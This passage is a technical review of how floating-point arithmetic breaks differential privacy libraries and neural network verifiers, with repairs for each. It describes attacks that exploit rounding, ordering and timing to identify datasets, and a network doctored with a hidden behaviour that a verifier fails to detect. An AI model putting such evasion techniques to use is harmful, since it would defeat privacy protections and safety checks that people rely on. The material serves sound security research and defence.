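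Repeated rounding, the effect in Mironov's example, can also break the usual bound. In single precision, 4,194,304 records of 4 add up to exactly 2^24. If a million records of −1 follow, the program subtracts them correctly, because the spacing between representable numbers just below 2^24 is 1. If one extra 4 comes before the negative values, the running total reaches 2^24 + 4, where the spacing is 2. Each subtraction of 1 then gives a tie that rounds back to 2^24 + 4. The extra record therefore changes the sum by 1,000,004 instead of 4. Kahan summation helps in this case because it retains the small amounts that ordinary addition drops.

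Reordering the same data can change the computed sum. In single precision, adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24. Take 2^24 ones and 2^23 twos, whose exact sum is 2^25. If the program adds the ones first, it reaches 2^24 without error, and each 2 then raises the total to the next representable number, so the answer is 2^25. If it adds the twos first, they bring the total to 2^24 and the ones have no effect, so the answer is 2^24, half the correct value.

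Whether this violates the guarantee depends on how the guarantee defines a dataset. Many definitions treat a dataset as an unordered collection, so two orderings of the same records are the same dataset and every output should have the same probability under both. Adding one person's record can also change the order of everyone else's data, because the database may then return its rows in a different order or divide them differently among machines.

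In shorter formats, rounding can cause large errors with far fewer records. In bfloat16, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, so 256 ones and 128 twos sum to 512 if the ones are added first, but to 256 if the twos are. Private training adds up many clipped gradients in each batch, which is a good reason to follow the JAX-Privacy guide's advice to sum them in at least single precision.

### The test on IBM's library

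According to Casacuberta and colleagues, "essentially all" differential privacy libraries add too little noise for these reasons. These include Google's library and diffprivlib, IBM's Python library.

One test ran diffprivlib on two neighbouring datasets of 33 records with a nominal ε of 0.5. An observer who saw only the noisy sum could identify the dataset in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. If the two datasets are equally likely beforehand, a true ε of 0.5 limits an observer to about 62% correct answers, so there should have been at least about 7,500 wrong answers.

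The error rate also roughly indicates the size of the fault. With Laplace noise at this setting, if the two sums were 32 times the claimed sensitivity apart, an observer who picks the sum nearer to the noisy output would be wrong about three times in 20,000. That gap, which a single rounding produces in the 33-record example above, corresponds to a real ε of about 16.

### Are the datasets too contrived to matter?

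No real table contains sixteen million ones followed by eight million twos, and few have values limited to two adjacent floating-point numbers. A reader could reasonably conclude that the failures undermine the theorem but put hardly anyone's privacy at risk.

Casacuberta and colleagues reply that some systems accept queries written by their users. Such a query can transform each record before the system adds the results, so the person asking can strongly influence which numbers are summed, even if the underlying table is ordinary. This reply seems decisive for the operators of such systems. In Airavat, one of the systems that Mironov examined, users' untrusted code processed each record and the system's own code added the results.

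This concern is weaker for an agency that chooses its own statistics and publishes them once. Nobody outside the agency can shape the values or their order, so an observer could exploit the faults only by luck. Google's documentation for its library similarly describes the faults as particularly concerning if an attacker controls some of a dataset's contents or its order. An attacker may not need a query language to control the contents, since people can often submit their own records. A certificate that states ε without restricting the data is also still false, even if only contrived datasets break it.

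### Repairs and their costs

Casacuberta and colleagues propose repairs that change how the program adds, or restrict what it adds, so that the claimed sensitivity is correct or nearly correct. These include limits on the size of the dataset, integer summation, split summation and randomised order.

A program can rule out overflow by limiting the number of records and checking that the limit times the largest permitted value fits in the integer type. With 64-bit integers and values up to a million, the limit can be about nine trillion records, so it rarely matters. With 32-bit integers, it would be 2,147. The check should use only public information. If the number of records is private, stopping with an error when there are too many reveals something about the data. The program can instead sum a random sample of the maximum size, though the result will be less accurate.

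For floating-point sums, the same limit makes it possible to bound the rounding error and add enough noise to cover it. Suppose there are at most n values, each at most M in absolute value. In double precision, each addition is off by at most about nM · 2^−53, so a sum computed from left to right is off by at most about n²M · 2^−53. The errors for two neighbouring datasets can have opposite signs, so we add twice this bound to Δ, the sensitivity of the exact sum. The result bounds the sensitivity of the computed sum, whatever the order of the records.

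The amount added to Δ to cover rounding depends heavily on the number format. For a million values between 0 and 1, Δ is 1 and the added amount in double precision is about 0.0002. A claimed ε of 0.5 was therefore never worse than about 0.5001, and the faults hardly matter for data like these. In single precision the added amount is about 119,000, and noise on that scale would swamp most answers. Pairwise summation still rounds, but each value passes through about 20 additions instead of up to a million, which cuts the single-precision amount to about 2.4. The program then needs a little over three times the original noise.

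A narrow range far from zero causes a different problem because even a tiny rounding error is large compared with the range's width, U − L. If the number of records n is public, the program can subtract L from each value, sum the remainders with noise, and then add back nL, which is not private. In the 33-record example, every remainder is either 0 or 2^−52, and double precision adds them exactly.

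Integer summation avoids rounding during the addition. The program converts each value to a whole number of fixed units, such as cents, before adding. This rounds each record separately, so one person's rounding cannot affect anyone else's contribution. Adding the values in any order also gives the same total, as long as it does not overflow. The program should add the noise in whole units too, because converting the total to floating point first could round it again.

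Using integers means trading precision against the number of records a sum can hold. With units of one millionth and values up to a million, each record may need a number as large as 10^12, and a 64-bit total has room for only about nine million records. Units of one hundredth raise that limit to about 92 billion, but rounding may then change each value by up to 0.005. Money and counts usually lose nothing to this rounding, but measurements that range over many orders of magnitude are harder to fit.

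Wraparound does not break privacy if the noise wraps in the same way. Adding whole-number noise to a wrapped total and wrapping again gives the same result as adding the noise to the exact total and wrapping once. The noisy exact total is already private, and wrapping it keeps it private. Privacy fails when the program wraps the sum and then adds noise in ordinary arithmetic. Even when privacy holds, a total that has wrapped is useless to the analyst.

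Many programs use saturation, which holds a total at the largest or smallest available number instead of wrapping. With saturation alone, the result still depends on the order of the data when they contain both positive and negative values. With 8-bit integers, whose maximum is 127, adding 100, 100 and −100 in that order gives 27, but adding 100, −100 and 100 gives 100. Split summation adds the positive values in one total and the negative values in another, with saturation in each, and combines them at the end. Both orders then give 27. Each total can only move towards its own limit, so order has no effect, and one record can't change either total by more than the size of that record's value. Combining a positive total with a negative one can't overflow. The method takes almost no computing time, but the answer is badly wrong if either total reaches its limit, as in this example, where the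 exact sum is 100.

Shuffling the records before adding them is a more general remedy for the effect of row order. Each shuffled version of one dataset then has an equally likely counterpart among the shuffled versions of its neighbour, which differs only in the one person's record and keeps everyone else in the same sequence. Comparing these pairs is enough for the privacy proof, which no longer has to allow for a complete rearrangement. Shuffling does not fix rounding or overflow within a given order, so the program still needs one of the other repairs. It also takes extra time, particularly when the data are spread over many machines, and makes the sum before noise harder for an auditor to reproduce.

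### What the libraries have done since

Google lets users of its library choose between floating-point and integer code, except in the Java version, which has no integer code. In a copy of its documentation saved in mid-2024, the company states that the floating-point code is still vulnerable to the rounding, repeated-rounding and reordering attacks, while the integer code is not. Two people can therefore use the same library with the same ε and get different protection. The protection depends on the number type and the programming language, so an assessor can't determine it from the library's name alone.

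The differential privacy blog *Ted is writing things* criticised diffprivlib and urged its maintainers at IBM to discourage people from using it on real data and to document its vulnerabilities. The maintainers replied that they had never meant anyone to deploy the library in production as it stood, and that they had amended its introductory notes to make this clearer. That is a reasonable position for a teaching tool, but the new notes do not fix the summation code. A team that has built a product on diffprivlib still needs evidence about that code in the version it runs.

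Some newer software leaves this work to a specialist library. DPSQL+, for example, uses OpenDP for its low-level sums. This helps only if the surrounding code passes the correct values and bounds to the library, and errors in that code are common. A 2026 audit described in the same blog found 13 previously unknown privacy violations across 12 open-source libraries. One typical mistake was calculating sensitivity from unclipped data.

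## Choosing a repaired noise sampler

Several repairs for faulty samplers failed because they improved the noise but did not protect the published sum of the noise and the true answer. Each repair that comes with a proof either rounds that sum, draws the published number directly, or uses only integer arithmetic.

### Two repairs that fail

In 2012 Mironov showed that two simple repairs do not work. Both try to produce better noise that any program could add to its answer, so that developers would have to write and prove correct only one piece of code.

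One repair, rounding the noise to a coarse grid before adding it, can leak more than the original fault. Suppose the grid consists of multiples of 2^−32. The gaps in the noise are much smaller than that, so the rounding hides them. If the true answer is 0 on one dataset and 1 on the other, the possible outputs are the same on both. But sensitivity is only an upper limit on the difference between the two answers. If they are 0 and 2^−33, every output on the first dataset is a multiple of 2^−32, and every output on the second lies halfway between two such multiples. A single output then always identifies the dataset, whereas the original fault left many outputs ambiguous.

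The other repair fills the gaps, so that the noise can take every double-precision value. It fails because the noise must still be added to the true answer. With noise of scale 1 and two datasets whose true answers are 0 and 1, at least a tenth of the outputs from the first dataset are still impossible on the second.

### The snapping mechanism

Mironov's own repair rounds the answer after adding the noise. For an answer with sensitivity 1, the user chooses a noise scale λ and a limit B on the size of the answer. The program then takes five steps:

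1. Clamp the true answer to the range from −B to B, so that anything outside becomes the nearer limit.
2. Draw U from all double-precision numbers between 0 and 1, giving each a probability proportional to the spacing around it.
3. Compute λ ln(U) with a correctly rounded logarithm, attach a random sign and add the result to the clamped answer.
4. Round the sum to the nearest multiple of Λ, the smallest power of two that is at least λ.
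5. Clamp the result to the range from −B to B again.

For example, if λ = 3, then Λ is 4, so a true count of 101 might come out as 96, 100 or 104, but never as 101.

In exact arithmetic, the last two steps reveal nothing more about the data, because they only process an answer that is already private. In floating-point arithmetic, the proof also has to show that rounding errors barely change the probability of each output. For a given sign, each output comes from a range of values of U, and rounding errors slightly shift the ends of that range. Because the grid is at least as coarse as the noise scale, the upper end of a typical range is at least e times the lower end, so a tiny shift barely changes the output's probability. On a very fine grid, a range might contain only one or two possible values of U, or none, which is how the original gaps arose.

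Mironov proved that the mechanism is ε-differentially private with

ε = 1/λ + 2^−49 · B/λ,

as long as B is between λ and 2^46 · λ. With λ = 3 and B = 1,000,000, the second term is about 6 · 10^−10. But it grows with B and reaches 1/8 at the upper limit, which could be far larger than the ε that the user intended. An assessor should therefore check B as well as λ.

Rounding to the grid moves the answer by at most Λ/2, which is less than λ. The Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4λ, so the loss of accuracy is moderate, although clamping also biases answers close to B. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, object that the mechanism gives up some privacy and accuracy compared with what is theoretically possible, and that it is hard to implement and analyse properly. One likely mistake is to use the logarithm from a standard mathematical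 library, because the proof needs correct rounding and these libraries do not guarantee it. The mechanism also covers only Laplace noise.

### Why later patches failed

Most privacy libraries developed their own patches instead of adopting the snapping mechanism. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (Haney, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2022) examined three of these libraries. Diffprivlib combined several random draws to make it computationally hard to work backwards from the noise. SmartNoise Core and OpenDP used a high-precision arithmetic library to generate noise without gaps. All three then added the noise to the answer in ordinary double precision.

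Adding noise to 1 in double precision always gives a multiple of 2^−53. Desfontaines explains this kind of result in *Tiny bits matter* with two cases. Noise of magnitude 1/2 or more is itself a multiple of 2^−53, so the sum is too. Smaller noise gives a sum between 1/2 and 3/2, where every double-precision number is a multiple of 2^−53. But adding noise to 0 leaves the noise unchanged, and noise of magnitude less than 1/2 is often not a multiple of 2^−53. An output that is not a multiple of 2^−53 therefore shows that the true answer was not 1.

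In all three libraries, about 25% of outputs revealed the answer this way at noise scale 1, the usual setting for a count with ε = 1. That rate is plausible because about 39% of Laplace noise at that scale is smaller than 1/2 in magnitude, and most of those values lie off the coarser grid. Such outputs are more common when the noise scale is smaller.

Mironov described this effect ten years before Haney and colleagues presented it as a new class of attack, and he gave it as the reason why filling the gaps does not work. Haney and colleagues added evidence that widely used libraries had made this mistake and that it also affected other calculations. Diffprivlib and SmartNoise Core, for example, estimated medians and other quantiles by dividing the range of answers at points taken from the data, privately choosing one interval and returning a random number inside it. The lower end of the interval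 affected the grid on which that number fell, so its last digits could reveal something about the data.

None of these patches came with a proof about the published sum, though the developers did take precautions. According to Desfontaines, OpenDP also changed the order of some operations and rounded in conservative directions. OpenDP and SmartNoise Core both made users switch on a flag before using floating-point features, and warned that these features might be dangerous. Secure mode in Opacus also lacks a proof about the published sum, and it too adds its noise to the gradient in the ordinary way.

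### Interval refining

Haney and colleagues propose drawing the published number directly from a Laplace distribution centred on the true answer, instead of adding noise to that answer. The result has the same probabilities as a real number drawn with unlimited digits and then rounded up to the next double-precision number. The unrounded number would already be private, so the rounded one is too.

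A computer cannot store unlimited digits, but it needs only enough of them to know how the number will round. The program finds them by narrowing an interval:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Cut the interval in half and keep one half at random.
3. Convert the two ends into possible answers. An end at 3/4, for example, becomes the value that the noisy answer has a 3/4 chance of falling below.
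4. If everything between the two answers rounds up to the same double-precision number, publish that number. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Suppose a computer can store only whole numbers, the true answer is 100.2 and the noise scale is 1. If the program first keeps the upper half, from 1/2 to 1, the noisy answer must be above 100.2. If it then keeps the lower half of that range, from 1/2 to 3/4, the noisy answer must be between 100.2 and about 100.9. Every value in that range rounds up to 101, so the program publishes 101. If it instead keeps the upper half, from 3/4 to 1, the noisy answer could be anything above about 100.9. It might round up to 101, 102 or more, so the program draws another random bit.

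Converting the ends involves a logarithm, which the computer can only approximate. The program uses the Arb library, whose functions return an interval guaranteed to contain the exact result. If that interval is too wide to determine the rounded value, the program draws more random bits and increases the precision, so an inaccurate logarithm can slow it down but cannot make it publish the wrong number.

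Tumult Labs, the authors' company, built this into its privacy platform. The Python version draws 63 random bits at a time, which made it about 40 times faster than drawing one at a time. In a test of 20 million draws, about 2% needed a second round and none needed a third. The sampler produces 30,000 numbers per second, which is fast enough for published statistics but not for training a large model. At that rate, a quadrillion draws would take about a thousand years, and VaultGemma needed several quadrillion.

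The method preserves pure differential privacy and loses accuracy only in the final rounding. It also works for other distributions, including the Gaussian, but it can't simply replace the noise in every algorithm. Some algorithms add noise to several scores and report only which is highest. Rounding each noisy score first would change each one's probability of being the highest. For these algorithms, Haney and colleagues suggest keeping an interval around each noisy score and refining the intervals until one lies entirely above the rest.

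### Exact noise in whole numbers

If the true answer is a whole number, the simplest repair is to add whole-number noise. Integer addition does not round, as long as the total fits in the integer type, so the only remaining task is to draw the noise with the right probabilities. The discrete Laplace distribution gives each whole number z the probability

Pr[Z = z] = (e^(1/t) − 1) / (e^(1/t) + 1) · e^(−|z|/t).

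Changing the true answer by at most Δ changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(Δ/t). Setting t = Δ/ε therefore gives pure ε-differential privacy, as in the continuous case. In the discrete Gaussian distribution, the probability of z is proportional to e^(−z²/(2σ²)).

These formulas contain powers of e, which a computer cannot store exactly. Canonne and colleagues avoid computing them by using a technique that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Suppose a program needs to answer "yes" with probability e^(−γ), where γ is a fraction between 0 and 1. It runs a series of random trials that succeed with probability γ, γ/2, γ/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It answers "yes" if that failure came on an odd-numbered trial. The first k trials all succeed with probability γ^k/k!, so the probability of "yes" is

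1 − γ + γ²/2 − γ³/6 + …,

which is the series for e^(−γ). Each trial only requires drawing a random whole number from a known range. With γ = 1/2, the third trial has a success probability of 1/6, so the program draws a number from 1 to 6 and counts a 1 as success.

The rest of the sampler consists of such yes-or-no draws and integer arithmetic. For Laplace noise with a whole-number scale t, the program counts how many draws with probability e^(−1) succeed in a row, multiplies the count by t and adds a random remainder smaller than t. It then attaches a random sign and starts again if the result is "minus zero", because otherwise zero would come up twice as often as it should. For Gaussian noise, the program draws a discrete Laplace value and accepts it with a probability that corrects the shape of the distribution. Each attempt succeeds more than 29% of the time, so the program rarely needs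 many attempts.

Canonne and colleagues proved that discrete Gaussian noise gives the same level of concentrated differential privacy as continuous Gaussian noise with the same σ. Concentrated differential privacy bounds a kind of average of the privacy loss, not its maximum, and can be converted to an (ε, δ) guarantee. For a count with σ = 10 and δ = 10^−5, ε is about 0.48. The variance of the discrete noise is at most σ², so for whole-number answers the repair does not reduce privacy or accuracy.

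The choice between Laplace and Gaussian noise depends mainly on the number of answers. For an overall guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 10^−6, discrete Laplace noise has lower variance than discrete Gaussian noise for up to about ten counts, but 69% higher variance for 100 counts. Laplace noise is the right choice for anyone who needs a pure guarantee (δ = 0), because Gaussian noise cannot give one.

A program that uses a discrete distribution may still sample from it inexactly. Canonne and colleagues point out that the US Census Bureau's prototype for the 2020 census used discrete Laplace noise without an exact sampler. An assessor therefore needs to know both the distribution named in the documentation and the sampler that produced the noise.

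### Answers that are not whole numbers

Averages, measurements and gradients need a grid finer than the whole numbers. Google's library draws discrete noise and rounds to a grid with a fixed spacing. Haney and colleagues found that this avoids the fault in the other three libraries, but they list several drawbacks. The developer has to choose the spacing in advance, which limits the range of numbers the method can handle safely. The guarantee includes a small δ, so it doesn't fit accounting that requires pure differential privacy. The method also doesn't extend easily to others, such as the exponential mechanism.

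Rounding the true answer to a grid can also increase its sensitivity. Two nearly equal answers may round to neighbouring grid points, so a grid with spacing h can increase the sensitivity of a single number by as much as h. For a list of d numbers, the sensitivity that Gaussian noise has to cover can increase by as much as h√d. With a billion parameters, √d is about 32,000, so the increase is small only if the spacing is far below 1/32,000 of the limit on each example's gradient. Jin and colleagues trained their small digit-recognition network with discrete Gaussian noise and found that a spacing of 0.001 gave the same accuracy as continuous noise.

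Privacy accounting is a bigger obstacle for training. DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from choosing each batch at random, and the tightest calculations of that benefit apply to continuous Gaussian noise. According to *Dithered Gaussian Mechanism for Randomness-Efficient Differential Privacy*, no equally tight calculation exists for discrete noise. This helps explain why floating-point Gaussian noise was still ubiquitous, particularly in DP-SGD, when *GPM* appeared in 2025.

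The dithered Gaussian mechanism is designed to avoid this problem. Its output has the same distribution as an ordinary Gaussian answer rounded to a grid with a randomly shifted starting point. The shift is public, and the rounding only processes an answer that is already private, so the existing calculations for Gaussian noise still apply and the sensitivity does not increase. The program works out the probability of each grid point from the Gaussian distribution and draws a point directly, without generating the Gaussian noise itself. It takes extra random bits only when the bits so far leave more than one point possible. It does most of this in double precision and switches to higher precision when a comparison is too close to decide.

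This sampler looks like the best published option for private training, given its low overhead. But the paper claims only "reduced exposure to floating-point vulnerabilities" for its training method, which is not a proof about the whole training program. For example, the gradients are still computed in floating point, and the sampler cannot correct an error in their sensitivity.

Putting every output on the same evenly spaced grid stops the answer from changing the spacing of the outputs, but the sampler must also give each grid point the right probability. Mironov noted that fixed-point algorithms, which keep a fixed number of digits after the point, were immune to the 2012 attack. But *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* analyses vulnerabilities in fixed-point samplers that several parties run together so that none of them learns the noise, which earlier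 work on continuous noise in that setting had ignored.

### Leaks through running time

An exact sampler can leak information through its running time. The sampler of Canonne and colleagues repeats a random trial until one fails, and a longer run of successes means larger noise. Someone who learned the size of the noise from the running time and saw the published number could narrow the true answer to two possibilities. Canonne and colleagues considered timing only for the attempts that the sampler rejects, which reveal nothing about the value it finally accepts.

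Jin and colleagues timed both the code released with that paper and the Laplace sampler in the Java version of Google's library. Google's sampler uses a binary search that takes longer to reach large, rare values. In both, the average running time rose linearly with the size of the noise.

They then tested a private sum of credit records in which one person's value was either 5,000 or 0. An observer who used both the running time and the published sum identified the right dataset 69.15% of the time at ε = 1, and up to 99.65% of the time at larger values of ε (the largest was 10).

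Those success rates do not show how much the timing contributed. Even with perfect Laplace noise, an observer who ignored the running time and picked whichever possible true sum was nearer to the published one would be right with probability 1 − e^(−ε/2)/2. That is about 69.7% at ε = 1 and 99.66% at ε = 10, almost exactly the reported rates. The straight-line relationship is better evidence of a leak, because it shows that the running time depends on the secret noise, and the privacy proof does not cover running time.

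The observer also needs favourable conditions, such as sharing a cloud machine with the program or timing their own queries. If computing the sum took much longer than drawing the noise, the observer could not detect a difference of a few microseconds. The method works less well when a program draws many noise values at once, as in DP-SGD.

One defence is to make every draw take the same time. Jin and colleagues padded each run of the private sum to 41 microseconds, which increased the total time by 10.5%. They chose that limit from a range covering 99.5% of noise values. The probability that a draw overruns the limit has to count towards δ, so a guarantee with δ = 10^−5 would need a limit that covers all but one draw in 100,000. A program can also generate a batch of noise in advance, when nobody can time it, and use one value per query.

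Another defence is to use a sampler that runs in fixed time. Kerschbaum, Lee and Wu (2025), in *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Near-Linear Deterministic Time*, describe one for discrete Laplace noise. It builds tables of probabilities in advance and uses the same bounded number of steps for every draw. The tables take more time and memory when ε is small. Because they are finite, the noise only approximates the discrete Laplace distribution, which by itself would give only the (ε, δ) guarantee. Mixing in a small share of uniformly random answers restores the pure guarantee and makes every answer in the permitted range possible on every dataset, but it slightly reduces accuracy.

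Google's Gaussian sampler uses a different method and did not have this timing leak. An assessor therefore has to check timing separately for each type of noise, even within one library.

### Samplers with machine-checked proofs

The proofs for these samplers are long, and a programmer can make mistakes when turning a sampler into code. SampCert, a project written in the proof language Lean, addresses both problems by having a computer check every step of a proof about the sampling program. It includes discrete Laplace and Gaussian samplers, a general definition of differential privacy, and tools for building larger private programs, with more than 12,000 lines of proof.

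SampCert includes proofs that its samplers produce the intended distributions and that adding the noise gives the stated level of privacy. According to the project's page on Reservoir, a directory of Lean packages, the proofs use results from Lean's main mathematical library, including the Poisson summation formula. Canonne and colleagues used the same formula to prove the privacy of discrete Gaussian noise. According to the same page, SampCert runs in AWS Clean Rooms Differential Privacy, an Amazon service that lets companies analyse combined data without showing each other the records.

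A proof checked in Lean is the strongest evidence available that a noise sampler is correct, but it rests on assumptions. The proof applies to the program as written in Lean, so the compiler or translator that turns it into running code must preserve its behaviour. The source of randomness must supply fair, independent bits, because a biased source would change every probability in the proof. The code that calls the sampler must also pass it the right sensitivity. A proof about the probabilities of outputs does not cover how long the program takes to produce them. Newer proof methods also cover some of the surrounding code, such as the part that stops answering queries once the privacy budget runs out.

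### Which libraries have a repair

In their 2023 talk *How to break, then fix, differential privacy on finite computers*, Desfontaines and Haney reported how five libraries had dealt with the coarser-grid fault. They had helped build one of the five, Tumult Analytics.

| Library | Status in 2023 | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| SmartNoise Core | Vulnerable | None, because the project had ended |
| Diffprivlib | Vulnerable | Snapping mechanism available for Laplace noise only |
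| OpenDP | Repaired | Rounding to a grid whose spacing the user can set |
| Google | Not vulnerable | Rounding to a fixed grid, with a small cost in privacy |
| Tumult Analytics | Not vulnerable | Interval refining |

On this evidence, OpenDP, Google's library and Tumult Analytics have repairs for floating-point noise, while diffprivlib has one only for users who choose the snapping mechanism. AWS Clean Rooms uses the machine-checked samplers. Among the training libraries, Opacus offers heuristic protection through its secure mode, and JAX-Privacy and TensorFlow Privacy offer nothing comparable.

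These repairs concern the noise, so a library that has one can still be unsafe in other ways. For example, Google's floating-point sums can still understate sensitivity, and a new fault in OpenDP's exact sampler became known in 2026. An assessor should ask for the library's version, the mechanism, the number type and any optional settings, then look for a proof that covers that combination.

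## Checking the arithmetic of a neural network verifier

Rounding can give a verifier's lower bound on the margin the wrong sign. Where the rounding happens depends on the verifier's method. Exact methods pass the whole network to a general-purpose solver, while bound propagation computes ranges of values layer by layer.

### Exact methods and solver tolerances

An exact method asks a solver whether any permitted input makes the margin zero or negative. Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which receive a number z and output y = max(0, z). If z always lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the verifier adds a switch a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

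y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

These constraints force y to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal z when a is 1. The rest of the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the question becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

The solver first lets every switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. If the easier problem has no solution, no counterexample exists. Otherwise the solver picks a switch, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and repeats the process on each branch. It has proved the property once it has ruled out every branch.

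Solvers do this in double precision and can rarely satisfy every constraint exactly, so they work with tolerances. They typically accept a constraint that is violated by up to 10^−6 and treat a switch within 10^−5 of a whole number as whole. If u is 1,000, a switch of 10^−5 counts as off, yet the neuron can still output 0.01. These tolerances admit points that the real network cannot produce. On their own, they tend to cause false counterexamples, which anyone can expose by running the network. A solver can also produce a false proof, which is harder to expose, by discarding a branch because of a rounding error or by stopping slightly above the true minimum.

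Verifiers also simplify the problem before solving it. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes how MIPVerify, a verifier of this kind, first bounds the input of every neuron. If a neuron seems to be always off, MIPVerify replaces the neuron's output with zero. A rounding error at this stage could remove part of the network's behaviour from the problem.

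Other exact verifiers use logic solvers, which combine case-by-case analysis of neurons with linear arithmetic. These solvers can in principle compute with exact real numbers or model every bit of a floating-point number. But Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found that the ones people used on neural networks all relied on inexact floating-point arithmetic for speed.

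### Bound propagation, with an example

Bound propagation starts with the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each neuron's output, until it has a lower bound on the margin. The simplest version keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. More precise versions keep linear bounds, such as y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for the ReLU neuron above. If the final bound is too loose, many tools split the problem into smaller pieces and try again.

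In exact arithmetic, the computed range always contains the true values. On a computer, rounding to the nearest floating-point number can move a lower bound up or an upper bound down, so the range may miss some of those values.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each range from 0.95 to 1.05 and feed two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, 1.29 · x₁) and h₂ = max(0, 1.08 · x₂).

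The margin is 2h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.19, which is smallest when h₁ is as low as possible and h₂ as high as possible.

| Quantity | Exact | Rounded to nearest | Rounded outward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest h₁ | 1.2255 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| Highest h₂ | 1.134 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Lower bound on the margin | −0.007 | 0.01 | −0.03 |

With ordinary rounding, the bound is 0.01 and the verifier certifies the network. The certificate is false, because the margin is −0.007 at x₁ = 0.95 and x₂ = 1.05. Each rounding error was less than 0.005, but both errors made the margin look larger, and the last layer doubled them.

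Outward rounding rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the computed range always contains the exact one. The lower bound on the margin is then −0.03, and the verifier returns "unknown". Outward rounding also leaves some true claims unproven. If the final constant were 0.17 instead of 0.19, the smallest margin would be 0.013 and the claim would be true, but outward rounding would give a lower bound of −0.01. In a deep network, each layer passes its widened ranges to the next, so more true claims are left unproven.

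### Counterexamples to verified claims

Jia and Rinard tested whether rounding could defeat verifiers on trained networks. They examined MIPVerify, running on the commercial solver Gurobi, and CROWN, which propagates linear bounds. They used two small networks, each with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. One classified MNIST digits and the other small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. The proven robustness rate was 94.63% for digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 44.73% for photographs when each pixel could change by up to 2/255.

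The team ran each network with five convolution routines available in PyTorch, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors (GPUs). They took 32 certified test images from each collection and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then searched within the certified distance for an image that the running network classified differently, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

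Of the 82 counterexamples, 66 were photographs and 16 were digits. The Winograd routine, which is faster but less accurate than the others, accounted for 32 of the counterexamples and failed on 25 of the 32 photographs. In 18 of the 82 cases, no search was needed because the network already misclassified the borderline image that MIPVerify had supplied.

All 82 counterexamples depended on altering the starting image, and the experiment did not refute the certificate of any original test image. A robustness score computed on a fixed public test set was therefore probably about right. The risk is greater for a system that certifies each input as it arrives, because someone may be able to choose a borderline input. The certificates were the same for all five routines but the number of failures was not, which suggests that the running network, and not only MIPVerify, contributed to the error.

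CROWN was less vulnerable. It certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify inputs so close to the borderline. Loose bounds also leave room for small rounding errors. To make CROWN fail, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well as the input, and they then found counterexamples with all five routines. This matters to anyone who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a stranger. Verifiers also commonly merge neighbouring layers to save time, so they round differently from a network that computes the layers separately.

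Jia and Rinard argue against certifying a distance of 0.1 and promising only 0.09999 as a precaution, because the error could exceed the difference. They point out that MIPVerify had returned "not a number" on some networks from which researchers had removed connections.

### A false proof from a complete verifier

Zombori and colleagues showed that the error in a verifier's arithmetic can be as large as the result. They designed a small network that has many counterexamples and used MIPVerify to search for one. They tried 8,500 versions of the network with each of three solvers, the commercial Gurobi and CPLEX and the free GLPK. Every time, the solver reported that no counterexample existed.

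They then built the same weakness into an ordinary digit classifier, so that a faint mark on an image made the classifier give the wrong digit. All of the test images were vulnerable, but MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% were, the same figure as for the unmodified classifier.

Zombori and colleagues attribute the failure to rounding and to the order of operations, which commercial solvers choose by rules that their makers keep private. Loose tolerances were not the cause, and stricter ones would not have revealed the rounding error, because it was as large as the correct value. Higher precision in the solver would not be a general solution either, since a designer could then make the network depend on a rounding error that the solver does not reproduce.

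The full demonstration covers only MIPVerify, but preliminary tests suggested that several other verifiers might be vulnerable. The paper also names two verifiers whose arithmetic is not rigorous enough for a proof. ReluVal computes its intervals carefully but uses ordinary rounding for the coefficients of its linear bounds, and the developers of nnenum deliberately accepted unreliable arithmetic for speed.

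The repair they tested randomly changes every weight by at most one part in a billion. The ordinary classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11%, and MIPVerify gave the same result as before for every test image. In the doctored classifier, the change had about an even chance of permanently switching off the hidden behaviour. Otherwise the behaviour survived, but MIPVerify then detected it on 98.3% of the test images. An assessor can repeat the test with new random changes, or approve the changed network instead of the original so that any behaviour the change switched off stays off.

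This defense takes little computation and is worth using on a network from an untrusted source. But it protects against only one attack design, and Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible. They argue that a reliable verifier has to account for every detail of the network's arithmetic, including each order in which parallel hardware might add the terms of a sum.

### Rounding outward in practice

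Outward rounding is the most direct proven repair, and a few verifiers already use it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured its effect on one of them, ERAN, using five image classifiers. In single precision, ERAN's GPU version certified almost nothing on four of the five. Even when Murray reduced the allowance for rounding to less than a sound verifier needs, ERAN still lost most of its certificates on three. These losses come from ERAN's cautious accounting for rounding error and do not mean that the networks are fragile.

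PyRAT, a closed-source verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, may do better. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that PyRAT's developers claim it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, but only on CPUs. PyRAT came third in the competition and proved 15 of 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But it ran on a machine with a GPU, so the result does not establish that outward rounding works for a network of that size.

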